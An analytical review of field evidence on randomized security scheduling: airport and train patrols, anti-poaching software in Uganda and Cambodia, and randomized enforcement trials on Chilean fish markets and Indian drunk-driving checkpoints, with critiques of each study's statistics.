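Senior police officers praised ARMOR. One told a congressional hearing that the airport had become safer over the previous year and a half, partly because of the software. Taylor and colleagues also cite a study by Israeli transportation security experts, who called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses. Experts like these would probably notice an obvious flaw, such as an important terminal with no patrols, but they are less likely to notice the kind of statistical pattern across months of schedules that a machine-learning attacker would look for.

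The Coast Guard also set up an Adversarial Perspective Team to assess targets from a terrorist's point of view. For the Boston study, the team imagined attackers with ties to al-Qaeda, taking into account their known aims, skills, resources and culture. It judged that the patrols would deter such attackers better after PROTECT than before.

Shieh and colleagues give no numbers for this and do not describe the team recording patrols for months and then trying to predict one. The team judged how the patrols looked to an attacker. It also supplied the better guidance for boat crews, so it was partly assessing the effect of its own advice.

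Taylor and colleagues considered testing the defenses at Los Angeles airport with a live "red team" that would try to get past them. They concluded that this would be costly and hard to repeat, and possibly dangerous because officers who had not been told might shoot. A single attempt would also be weak evidence about a random schedule. If a checkpoint covers a road 40% of the time, a red team with no inside knowledge gets through 60% of the time.

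### Controlled comparisons on Los Angeles trains

Fare evasion is common and comparatively harmless, so researchers could run an experiment that an airport would not allow. Over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013, pairs of officers checked tickets on the 22-station Blue Line. On 11 days their phone gave them a computed schedule, and on the other 10 it gave them a schedule of moves picked at random, with each possible move equally likely. The officers did not know which kind they had.

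| Average per 30 minutes | Computed schedule | Equal-probability schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| All captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |

Officers caught 63% more fare evaders under the computed schedule than under the other schedule, a difference that Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues found statistically significant. Nearly all of the increase came from checking more people, since officers caught 16.0% of the passengers they checked under the computed schedule and 15.7% under the other. The software used the number of riders on each train and at each station to send officers where the crowds were.

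Sending officers to the crowds has a benefit separate from unpredictability. A fixed post at the busiest station might have caught as many people in three weeks. The researchers acknowledge this and say they had no time to test it. They expect riders would eventually learn where a fixed post was and avoid it.

The significance test also overstates the strength of the evidence. It treats each half hour as a separate observation, on the grounds that officers check different passengers each time. But half hours from the same patrol share the same officers, day and part of the line. The experiment covered 21 days, and its effective sample size is closer to 21 than to the 54 or so half hours.

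The records of how officers departed from the schedule may matter more for understanding attackers who learn. Officers were forced to change the two kinds of schedule about equally often, 18 and 16 times, mostly because they were writing citations or helping people. They could also ask for a change if they thought another place would be more productive, which they never did with the computed schedule but did on 8 of the 10 days with the other one.

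The equal-probability schedule was therefore a mixture of random moves and officers' hunches, which makes the computed schedule's lead more impressive. The officers' changes also suggest that people follow a schedule when it sends them to places that seem worthwhile and override it when it seems pointless. A schedule that protects against a patient attacker will sometimes send guards to quiet places, and officers are most tempted to replace those assignments with their own habits.

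Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues say that riders could not have learned the schedule in 21 days of patrols lasting at most two hours, so the experiment tested it only against riders who had not adapted to it. Their design relied on the theorem that the best schedule against an informed attacker in a zero-sum game is also the best against an uninformed one. Deterrence would even have reduced the number of people caught, because riders who expect an inspection buy tickets. The researchers proposed a trial of about a year to see how riders react, but noted that agencies prefer to avoid long experiments that interfere with daily security.

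*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of MOPSS against human schedulers. About 80 officers protected ten stations in a one-day counter-terrorism exercise, using human-made schedules in the first session and computed ones in the second. Every half hour, observers at each station completed a questionnaire rating their agreement with 12 statements about security there. The computed schedules scored higher on 11 of them.

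The order of the schedules is a problem because the officers had already practiced for three hours before the computed ones began. The observers rated how secure a station seemed, but those ratings would not show whether someone watching for several weeks could predict the patrols. A two-day trial of the crime patrols led to five citations and two arrests, and there was no other schedule for comparison.

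### Audits and current status

Air marshals have received the most independent scrutiny, mainly from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) examined how the Federal Air Marshal Service chose flights and whether that approach had been independently evaluated. It reviewed a classified evaluation from July 2006, three years before IRIS. The service later evaluated IRIS itself and told the researchers that the system met its requirements, but disclosed no details.

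Later audits raise the question of how much random scheduling determines which flights air marshals cover. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) recommended that the service better account for risk when assigning marshals. In a follow-up, GAO found that the service prioritized covering as many flights as possible with passengers who matched the TSA's intelligence-based screening rules. In November 2020, officials said they were reconsidering their approach again, and GAO closed one of its 2016 recommendations as not implemented. An HSToday article on another GAO review reports that marshals get between one and 72 hours' notice before a flight.

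Such short notice makes the day's draw harder to leak. But the equilibrium guarantee does not cover assigning marshals according to who has bought a ticket unless the model includes that reaction. Attackers have some control over who buys tickets, so if they learned how the service responds, they might be able to influence where marshals go, much as a poacher might mislead rangers who learn from past attacks. The rules are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious this risk is.

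The TSA also had no measurable goals for the air marshals' daily operations, according to a Homeland Security inspector general finding reported in FEDweek's *IG Questions Value of Deploying Air Marshals for Border Service*. It therefore could not tell how aviation security was affected when it sent groups of 200 or more marshals to the southwest border between 2019 and 2023. The service's appropriation in fiscal 2023 was $735 million, according to GAO (2024). If the TSA cannot measure the effect of removing 200 marshals, it probably cannot measure the effect of scheduling them differently.

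Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (June 2016) reported, citing Tambe, that all the applications were still in use. PROTECT was running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, and ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by Tambe's former students. That account is ten years old, so it does not establish which systems the agencies use in 2026, or whether IRIS still has a significant role alongside the intelligence-based rules.

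### What a test with a learning attacker would need

None of these evaluations trained a machine-learning attacker on the records of a deployed schedule. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker that learned simple sequences, but it learned them from simulated schedules. Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2010 that simulated attackers could use machine learning to discover flaws in a system, and called the idea "as yet unexplored".

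An agency could run such a test without any risk to the public. It would train a program on the first part of its patrol log, have the program choose a target for each later day, and score the choices with the agency's own payoffs. The benchmark is an attacker who knows only each day's coverage probabilities, so the log would have to record those probabilities as well as the patrols. Any gain over this benchmark must come from patterns in the schedule or from luck.

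| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| The probabilities behind every draw | Calculating the benchmark |
| The original draw and any draws that users rejected | Finding flaws in the random number generator and biases in choosing among draws |
| Every manual change, with its time and reason | Finding habits that people add to the schedule |
| Where guards actually were, and when | Testing the schedule that attackers really face |
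| Which posts an outsider could see | Giving the program only what a real attacker could observe |
| Changes to the payoffs, and what prompted them | Testing whether an attacker could predict or provoke the agency's reactions |

The log must also be long. Suppose the police put a checkpoint on one of five roads each day, chosen with equal probability, so the benchmark attacker meets it on 20% of days. If patterns in the schedule let a trained program cut this to 15%, the police would need about a year of daily records, beyond those used for training, to have a good chance of telling the improvement from luck. A large flaw, such as the old rule against repeating a road, would show up within weeks. Schedules with many time slots a day would provide data faster, as long as the software draws each slot separately.

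Agencies could hardly publish a log like this, because it would be just as useful to a real attacker. They would have to run the test themselves or give access to researchers with security clearance. The Los Angeles phones already recorded some of the needed data, namely the schedule, the delays and every change that officers asked for.

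## Field tests in wildlife reserves

Poachers strike far more often than terrorists, so wildlife rangers have a long record of attacks, which airport police lack. Most of the recorded attacks are snares, wire loops that poachers hide to trap animals. Since 2014, researchers and rangers in Uganda, Malaysia and Cambodia have tested PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), which Tambe's group and its partners built to plan patrols from such records. The tests provide good evidence that rangers can predict where poachers will strike, but they did not measure whether poachers can anticipate the patrols.

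### How PAWS turns records into routes

*AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview by the system's developers, divides PAWS into three parts, which predict poaching, decide how much patrol effort each area gets, and fit routes to the terrain. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) describe the prediction step. They split a park into cells of one square kilometer and time into three-month periods. For each cell, the model uses about 20 features, such as slope, animal density and the distance to the nearest river, road, village and patrol post. It also uses the distance rangers walked there in the previous period, in case earlier patrols scared poachers away. From three years of records, it learns in which cells rangers are likely to find signs of poaching.

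A snare proves that poachers were there, but a patrol that finds nothing may have missed one. Finds are also rare. Each record covers one cell over one period, and rangers found signs of poaching in 4.7% of records in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda and 0.36% in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. PAWS therefore trains 10 to 20 models on different selections of the data. Each model uses every record with a find, but counts a cell as free of poaching only if rangers found nothing after walking farther than a threshold, such as 3 km, and discards the other empty records. On years held back from training, the combined models ranked a cell with a find above a cell without one about 70% of the time in the Ugandan parks and 78% in Srepok, compared with 50% for guessing.

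The planner uses the model's estimate of how the chance of a find in each cell rises with the distance walked there. It divides a fixed amount of patrolling among routes that start and end at a patrol post, maximizing expected finds minus a penalty where the prediction is uncertain. It produces a set of routes and the share of patrols that should follow each. Xu, Gholami and colleagues calculate that the penalty increases snare detection by 30% on average, but they scored the plans with the same penalty they had used to compute them, not with field results.

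This planner varies the routes because extra patrolling in a cell eventually adds little to the chance of finding something. It has no separate reward for being hard to predict. If one route still had the highest expected yield no matter how often rangers used it, the planner would choose it every time.

### The trials that reshaped the route planner

An earlier version of PAWS failed in the field because some of its routes crossed impractical terrain. In *PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) describe a three-day trial in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2014 and a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest that November. One route in Uganda went straight across a body of water, so the rangers walked along the shore instead. A route in Malaysia crossed such steep ground that the rangers chose another direction.

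The early version also computed coverage probabilities that no set of routes could produce, a problem that also arises with air marshals' tours. For example, it might give the base camp's cell little coverage even though every route starts there.

Fang and colleagues solved both problems by building a virtual street map. They split the forest into 50-meter squares and linked points along ridgelines, streams and river banks, which animals, poachers and rangers all use. They also converted climbs into extra walking distance, counting each kilometer of ascent on gentle slopes as 8 km on flat ground. The map still allowed about a trillion routes, so the program generates only the few it needs to match the desired coverage. Since nobody knew exactly how many animals each cell held, the program looks for the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible plan, a rule called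 minimax regret.

The program assumes that poachers know the patrol probabilities but choose cells imprecisely, like the volunteers in the laboratory experiments. Because the game is zero-sum, planning for imprecise poachers means giving up the guarantee against poachers who choose precisely, as it did for the Coast Guard in Boston.

The program suggested 12 routes on average, leaving out those with a probability below one in a thousand. A human planner then planned patrols based on these suggestions. Fang and colleagues point out that rangers find familiar routes easier, because they spend less time checking maps and getting around obstacles. But poachers would easily notice if rangers kept to such routes and move elsewhere. The researchers therefore added a setting for how often a team goes to new ground.

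Over 130 km of randomized patrols, rangers found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometer, such as old camps and marked trees. Earlier patrols in the same forest had found 0.57 per kilometer over 625 km, but the researchers call the comparison unfair because those patrols were surveying tigers. On the 20 km of randomized patrols that crossed new ground, rangers found 1.09 signs per kilometer, which is only about 22 signs. Fang and colleagues expected randomization to help in the long term, but these trials did not measure that.

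### Predictions tested in Queen Elizabeth

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues reported the first field test of a model that predicts poaching. They had found that decision trees, which sort cells by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted poaching in Queen Elizabeth better than models based on theories of human choice. On data from 2015, the trees scored 3.46 on a measure that allows for snares the rangers missed. The leading behavioral model scored 1.08, and a rule that predicts poaching everywhere scored 1.

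In one field test, researchers chose two areas of about 9 square kilometers each, where a model predicted several attacks and rangers had rarely patrolled. The rangers received coordinates in each area and used their own judgment about where to search. In one month, the rangers made 25 finds of illegal activity, including a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares, compared with a historical average of 2.28 finds a month in and around these areas.

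This tenfold increase is weak evidence for the model. Nineteen of the 25 finds were signs of trespassing. Without those, rangers made 6 finds, about three times the average of 2.08. The comparison also does not adjust for how far the rangers walked, and they would find more in a neglected area just by going there more often. The test had no comparison area with a low predicted risk, which would have helped to separate the effect of the model's predictions from the effect of extra patrols.

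Gholami and Ford (2017) ran a larger test with a comparison group. They listed 544 areas of nine cells each that lay within 5 km of a patrol post and that rangers had patrolled neither very often nor very rarely. Only 50 of these areas were high-risk, meaning the model predicted poaching in at least five of the nine cells. They chose 5 high-risk and 22 low-risk areas and did not tell the rangers which were which. The table gives the results of the first five months.

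| Group | Areas | Distance walked (km) | Snare sightings | Sightings per 100 km | Areas with any sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5 | 130 | 15 | 11.6 | 2 |
| Low risk | 22 | 322 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 |

Rangers saw snares about nine times as often per kilometer in the high-risk areas, but this is weaker evidence for the predictions than the number of sightings suggests. All 15 sightings there came from two areas, and the published average and standard deviation imply that one of them had 12. If the predictions were worthless and snares turned up in five of the 27 areas by chance, two or more of those five would be high-risk areas about 22% of the time.

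### Murchison Falls and Srepok

Xu, Gholami and colleagues then tested the predictions in two more parks, with three levels of risk instead of two. In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, they chose blocks of four cells that rangers had rarely patrolled. In Srepok, they used blocks of nine cells and discarded the half that rangers had patrolled most. From the rest, they took blocks in the top, middle and bottom fifths of predicted risk. They narrowed these to five blocks per group using the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads. In both parks, the rangers received the locations but not the predictions.

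Success meant finding any sign of poaching in a cell. The table gives the share of patrolled cells where rangers found one.

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

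The model ranked the three groups correctly in all four periods, and Xu, Gholami and colleagues found the differences statistically significant in both parks. The evidence from Murchison Falls is weaker than the table suggests, because rangers walked about 5 km in each high-risk cell and only 2 to 2.5 km in the others. For every 100 km walked, they found signs of poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells. This measure somewhat understates poaching in the high-risk cells, since it counts a cell once however many snares it holds. Still, part of the high-risk group's lead came from more thorough searching. The researchers interpret the extra effort as a sign that the rangers' own experience agreed with the model.

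The best evidence comes from Srepok. Rangers there covered nearly equal distances in high-, medium- and low-risk cells, and for every 100 km they found signs of poaching in 12, 4 and 0 cells, respectively.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month. This increase is harder to credit to the model because Xu, Gholami and colleagues do not report what share of the snares came from high-risk blocks. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but they found it in only 19 cells in the test blocks over two months, so some of the snares probably came from elsewhere in the park. The number of rangers had also more than doubled since 2016.

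### What poachers can learn about rangers

In all of these tests, researchers chose places to search and counted what the rangers found. None tested whether poachers can predict where rangers will go. That would require giving a person or a program what a poacher could observe, such as tracks and missing snares, and counting how often it picked a cell that rangers did not visit.

Better predictions of poachers could make rangers easier to predict. PAWS favors cells based on features that poachers also know, such as nearby rivers, roads and animals, so a poacher who understood the method could guess those cells without watching a patrol. Gholami and Ford left the risk groups off their published map to avoid helping ivory poachers.

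Researchers disagree about how closely poachers watch patrols. Fang and colleagues assume that poachers observe the patrol probabilities. De Nittis and Trovò write that frequent attackers such as poachers generally do little surveillance before each attack. Kar, Ford and colleagues suggest that poachers may know only where rangers went in the past. They built this assumption into the leading behavioral model, but the new version did no better than simply predicting attacks everywhere. This result is weak evidence about what poachers know, because the original model did little better.

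Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) argue in *Game Theory on the Ground* that poachers learn about patrols mainly when their snares disappear. Rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park recorded 89,491 observations between 2010 and 2016. Of these, 2,063 concerned poaching, and only 111 were direct sightings of poachers. The paper also cites an earlier study, which estimated that rangers remove only 10% of snares.

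A poacher who learns patrol patterns only from which snares go missing will learn slowly. If rangers remove 5% of the snares in one valley and 10% in another, a poacher would have to set about 430 snares in each valley to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that rangers find each snare independently, and the poacher would need more if a patrol that finds one snare tends to find its neighbors too. Machine learning cannot make up for this shortage of data, but a gang that pools its losses would learn faster, and so would anyone who can follow boot prints or motorbike tracks.

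Fei Fang, one of the developers of PAWS, described ranger patrols in most parks as "reactive rather than pro-active, and habitual" (quoted in Research & Development World). Patrol records support this. Gholami, Yadav and colleagues (2019) report in *Don't Put All Your Strategies in One Basket* that many patrols stay close to their posts or in easily reached places. Some parts of the parks that Xu, Gholami and colleagues studied had never been patrolled. A poacher who lives nearby can learn such a pattern without statistical analysis.

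Patrol habits also bias the rangers' own model, because rangers cannot find snares where they never go. Ecologists call this the silent victim problem. A model trained on these records may predict little poaching in a neglected area, so rangers keep neglecting it. Researchers tried to guard against this by running the field tests in areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, though Gholami and Ford left out the most neglected ones.

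### Deterrence and displacement

If poachers learn where rangers have been, they should avoid those places afterwards. Xu, Perrault and colleagues looked for this in patrol records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. Their model estimates the chance of finding poaching in a cell from how attractive the cell is to poachers, how far rangers walk there now, and how far they walked there in the previous period. It has to include the current distance because rangers who search more find more snares. Some earlier studies left this out, so a drop in finds could have meant either less poaching or less searching.

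More past patrolling was associated with fewer finds in every version of the analysis. With three-month periods in Queen Elizabeth, an extra 1.4 km of past patrolling in a cell lowered the odds of a find by about 7%, while an extra 1.6 km of current patrolling doubled the odds. With yearly periods, a comparable increase in past patrolling lowered the odds by about 26%.

Past finds, which usually meant that rangers had removed snares, had an even larger effect in most versions. With yearly periods, they lowered the odds by about 40%. Xu, Perrault and colleagues take this as evidence that poachers respond more to losing snares, which they notice, than to patrols they never see.

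This last result may be partly an artifact of the model, which gives each cell its own average. This creates a negative link between one year and the next even if poachers ignore patrols. Suppose rangers find snares in a cell in two of seven years, in random order. After a year with a find, only one find remains among the other six years, so the chance of a find the next year is 17%, compared with 33% after a year without one. The distortion is strongest when there are few periods, as in the yearly analysis, where the measured effect was also strongest.

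The figures for the two parks may also not be independent. Three rows of results for Murchison Falls match three rows for Queen Elizabeth to within 0.005 on every coefficient, in the analyses of both past walking and past finds. Such a close match is very unlikely for two different parks, so the tables may contain some of the same data twice. It is safer to treat the study as evidence from one park.

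Xu, Perrault and colleagues also found that poaching was more likely in cells whose neighbors had more finds in the previous period. They call this displacement, meaning that poachers move to a neighboring cell after losing snares, but a wave of poaching spreading across a neighborhood would produce the same pattern. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) tests displacement more directly, using patrols instead of finds. In Queen Elizabeth, poaching in a cell tended to be higher in the period after more patrolling in neighboring cells, and lower after more patrolling in the cell itself.

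Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Among the studies that Xu, Perrault and colleagues review, one compared four protected areas and found that more patrols reduced snaring in only one of them. Another found less poaching within 8 km of patrol posts but did not test whether patrols caused the difference. Rangers chose where to patrol in all of these studies, so the evidence is weaker than that from a trial that assigns patrols at random.

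Even if the effect is real, it shows only that poachers react to past patrols. They could do so by learning roughly how often rangers visit each area, which they already know in the Stackelberg model, without being able to predict the next patrol. Prediction would be a greater concern if rangers always followed poachers into neighboring cells, because poachers could learn that reaction too.

### Planners that keep learning

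If poachers move in response to patrols, a plan based on old records goes out of date. Haas and Ferreira (2018) designed a planner for police patrols against poachers that updates its estimates of what different types of poachers want whenever new information about their routes arrives. It quickly detects real changes in behavior, but an organized gang could just as quickly skew its estimates by laying a false trail.

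Gholami, Yadav and colleagues designed MINION, which also corrects for the bias in patrol records. It combines a planner that uses a model trained on old records with one that starts with no data. In a fixed share of rounds, the second planner sends the patrol through a cell picked at random. In the other rounds, it adds random noise to its estimate of what patrols will find in each cell and chooses the best feasible route. MINION shifts between the two planners according to how well each has done so far.

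The second planner weights each find by 1 divided by the chance that the patrol would visit that cell. Suppose that over 100 rounds, rangers visit cell A with probability 0.5 and make 10 finds there, and visit cell B with probability 0.05 and make 2 finds. In the raw records, A looks five times as dangerous as B. After weighting, A's finds count as 20 and B's as 40, so B looks twice as dangerous as A, although an estimate based on two finds is very uncertain. The correction works only if rangers choose routes at random with known probabilities. Randomizing patrols therefore helps rangers estimate where poachers are active, in addition to making the patrols harder to predict.

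In simulated games, the methods of Gholami, Yadav and colleagues did about 100% better than earlier planners. The researchers also proved that the second planner is a no-regret algorithm, meaning that in the long run it does about as well on average as the best single route. But this comparison holds the attacks fixed, whereas real poachers would soon notice a route that never changed, so the theorem does not establish how well MINION does against poachers who adapt to its plans. The theorem also assumes that rangers find every snare in the cells they visit, but they remove only an estimated 10%.

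*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* uses minimax regret to plan patrols when it is uncertain how poachers will behave. Suppose rangers can either stay in the north or rotate between north and south. If poachers give up after losing snares, staying saves 10 animals and rotating saves 6. If poachers move south instead, staying saves 5 and rotating still saves 6. A planner that considers only the worst outcome would rotate. A planner using minimax regret would stay, because staying saves at most 1 animal fewer than the better plan, while rotating can save 4 fewer. Minimax regret avoids large mistakes but can allow small losses to poachers who adapt.

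*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) models poachers with a diffusion model, the type of generative AI behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. In this case it generates patterns of poaching, which can be more complicated than earlier models allowed. The planner then chooses at random among several patrol plans, each of which is itself a mixed strategy. The paper proves that, with enough computation, its algorithm very probably comes close to an equilibrium of the game it defines. The proof does not establish that real poachers will behave as the model predicts. If poachers began to study patrols with better tools, their behavior might no longer resemble the records the model learned from.

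## Randomized field trials: offenders who learn enforcement patterns

The tests with rangers measured what patrols found, but no group of poachers faced a more predictable schedule than another. To measure what offenders gain from learning a routine, researchers have to expose some offenders to a regular enforcement schedule and others to an irregular one. Two large trials did this, one with fish vendors in Chile and one with drunk drivers in India.

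### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a cheap and badly overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe a trial they ran with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Most hake reaches consumers through street markets. Vendors travel in groups called circuits. A circuit might set up in one neighborhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The trial covered 106 circuits in five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago.

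The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to no inspections. At each inspection, two officials searched every fish stall in a market. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. In 39 of the inspected circuits, officials were supposed to come at the same time on the same days every week. In the other 44, the researchers varied the days at random but kept the weekly number of visits the same. They also assigned 49 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to two, independently of how predictable the visits were.

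Vendors were unlikely to admit illegal sales to a surveyor, so the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, like the markets' typical customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls during the ban. They asked for hake even if none was on display and recorded whether they could buy it. They did not know which circuits had inspections, and the inspectors did not know about the study.

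Inspections reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points beyond the decline in circuits that had neither inspections nor the trial's other treatment, an information campaign. When the researchers also counted fish that vendors hid or passed off as frozen, the reduction was 13.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The table uses this broader count. Its ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and its costs are the researchers' estimates.

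| Treatment | Change in share of stalls selling hake (points) | Range | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | −6.0 | −22 to +10 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | −19.2 | −38 to −1 | $4.51 |
| Two inspections a week | −7.0 | −26 to +12 | $17.79 |
| One inspection a week | −16.2 | −34 to +1 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign only | −13.1 | −28 to +1 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable inspections had about three times the effect of predictable ones. If predictability made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Unpredictable inspections cost about 10% more to run because inspectors had to be available on more days, but were much cheaper per fish saved.

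The actual schedules differed less than planned. Inspectors recorded a visit in only 69% of the circuits assigned to inspections. Among circuits assigned two visits a week that received at least one, those with unpredictable schedules averaged 5.8 visits on 3.2 different weekdays, and those with predictable schedules averaged 5.1 visits on 2.5 weekdays. Even the predictable schedules were therefore loose, which would normally make the difference in sales smaller.

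A vendor can notice a strict routine after a few visits. If inspectors picked one of five market days at random each week, three visits in a row would fall on the same weekday only 4% of the time. But circuits with one predictable visit a week had only 1.3 recorded visits on average, too few to reveal a routine. Vendors probably learned about weekdays mostly in the circuits with more visits.

Because each circuit moves between neighborhoods, a weekly inspection routine also left some of its markets uninspected. For a given number of visits, each additional market that inspectors covered was associated with a further 9-point drop in hake sales in the second half of the month. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also compared weekdays within the same circuit. Vendors were 25 points less likely to sell hake on weekdays that inspectors never visited than on other weekdays in the first half of the month,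 and 6 points less likely in the second half. Sales therefore shifted towards the uninspected days, though they remained less common on those days than on the others. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because inspectors chose which markets to visit partly for convenience. The researchers also had not specified their tests of learning in advance.

### How vendors got past the inspectors

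Some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind their price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it was frozen fish caught in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it.

Many vendors told the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was really fresh. The timing also suggests that it was usually fresh. Fish left over from August would be most common early in September, but the shoppers found more "frozen" hake in the second half of the month. Stalls without a freezer were at least as likely to sell it as stalls with one.

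In the inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. About 4% of vendors used one of these two methods in uninspected circuits within 10 km of an inspected one, but the shoppers found neither method in uninspected circuits farther away. Vendors may therefore have learned from each other as well as from their own inspections.

By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid it or claimed it was frozen. After a fourth inspection, virtually all of them did. Inspectors detected illegal hake at only 11% of the stalls they searched, about a third of the rate the mystery shoppers found.

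### Why more inspections may have worked less well

Evasion could explain why two inspections a week seemed to reduce sales less than one. The evidence for this difference is weak, since chance would produce a gap at least as large 28% of the time. But the weekly results fit the explanation. Sales fell by similar amounts in both groups at first, and by the end of the month vendors inspected twice a week were selling more hake than those inspected once.

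In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, each inspection raises a vendor's estimate of the chance of another inspection, which discourages selling. But the vendor also learns from each inspection how inspectors search, which makes evasion more effective.

Under their simulation settings, the second effect can outweigh the first. A fine costs 18, hiding the fish costs 0.1, and selling hake earns between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the vendor. Suppose one vendor has had ten inspections after 20 periods and another has had six. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for both.

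| | Ten inspections | Six inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection | 20% | 13% |
| Chance that hiding the fish works | 70% | 35% |
| Expected cost of selling openly | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| Expected cost of selling hidden fish | 1.18 | 1.66 |

In the model, vendors don't sell openly whether they expect six inspections or ten. With six, hiding costs more than even the most profitable vendor would earn, so nobody sells. With ten, about a third of vendors would earn enough to cover the cost of hiding. More inspections lead to more sales only until all vendors know the tricks for hiding. After that, vendors who expect more inspections sell less.

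In an earlier version of *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) credit the idea to Okat's 2016 model of auditing, in which people learn to exploit the weaknesses of any audit method they face many times, and auditing less often slows their learning.

A vendor learns how inspectors search mainly by being inspected, so sending more inspectors gives the vendor more observations. The attacker that Blum and colleagues studied instead observes the guards every day, however many guards there are, and estimates the coverage probabilities better by watching for more days.

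The zero-sum guarantee does not cover this kind of learning, because a security game assumes that a guard is equally effective at every visit. In the simulation, inspectors come in either 50% or 30% of periods. If evasion works 70% of the time at the higher inspection rate and 35% at the lower one, a vendor who hides fish has a 15% chance of a fine with frequent inspections and a 19.5% chance with infrequent ones. Inspectors might fix this by opening the coolers and refusing the frozen-fish excuse, but a better schedule would not.

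### Informing customers instead

The competing approach in the Chilean trial was to reduce demand. The fisheries service sent letters to about 20,000 homes and distributed 80,000 flyers and 3,000 posters asking people not to eat hake in September. The researchers randomly chose which neighborhoods received them.

The campaign alone reduced hake sales by about 13 percentage points, as much as inspections did on average. Combining the two reduced sales no more than either did alone. Shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in circuits with only the campaign, apparently because vendors used these methods to fool inspectors and had no reason to hide fish from customers who didn't want it.

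The estimate depends on which markets count as treated. Shoppers often visit markets outside their own neighborhood, so the researchers counted a market as treated if most neighborhoods in its municipality had received the campaign. When they counted only markets in neighborhoods that had received it, the estimated reduction fell from 13 points to 7. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. Customers in campaign areas also reported buying hake about half as often as others, but some may have known which answer the researchers hoped for.

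The Chilean government expanded the consumer campaign during the 2016 ban. Unpredictable inspections were slightly cheaper per fish saved, but officials expected vendors to find new ways around them. In a security game, a campaign like this makes every target less valuable to the attacker and has no schedule for the attacker to learn. It would do little against an attacker who does not depend on willing customers.

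### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, compared fixed and rotating checkpoints in a trial covering 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Drivers there had almost no experience with checkpoints. In areas where the police station was assigned no crackdown, surveyors saw a checkpoint on only 7 of 925 nights.

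Each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the best place and 72 to move checkpoints among all three on random days. The other 76 stations had no crackdown. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months. With two checkpoints a week, the best road would have a checkpoint on 29% of evenings if the location were fixed, while under rotation each of the three roads would have one on about 10% of evenings.

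The table shows changes relative to stations without a crackdown. The figures for accidents and deaths cover the crackdown and the following 90 days.

| Outcome | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at night | −8% | −35% |
| Deaths at night | −22% | −36% |
| Drunk drivers caught on the second-best road in a final check | −32% | −63% |

The results are clearest for accidents, where the gap between fixed and rotating checkpoints would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Deaths are rarer, and the difference in deaths between the two methods is not statistically significant. The paper's abstract attributes reductions of 17% in accidents and 25% in deaths to rotating checkpoints, but its main text gives those figures for all the crackdowns combined.

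Surveyors who monitored the checkpoints also found signs that drivers were learning. The number of drunk drivers caught per night fell by about 0.1 with each week of the crackdown at fixed checkpoints, but hardly fell at rotating ones. The overall average was 1.3 a night. Holding fixed checkpoints more often also reduced the number caught each night, while holding rotating ones more often did not. Since accidents did not fall significantly around the fixed checkpoints, Banerjee and colleagues conclude that many drunk drivers had changed roads instead of staying sober.

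Sober drivers seem to have avoided the checkpoints too, perhaps because some had no license or disliked the delay. Only 2% to 3% of drivers were drunk, but traffic fell by far more than that.

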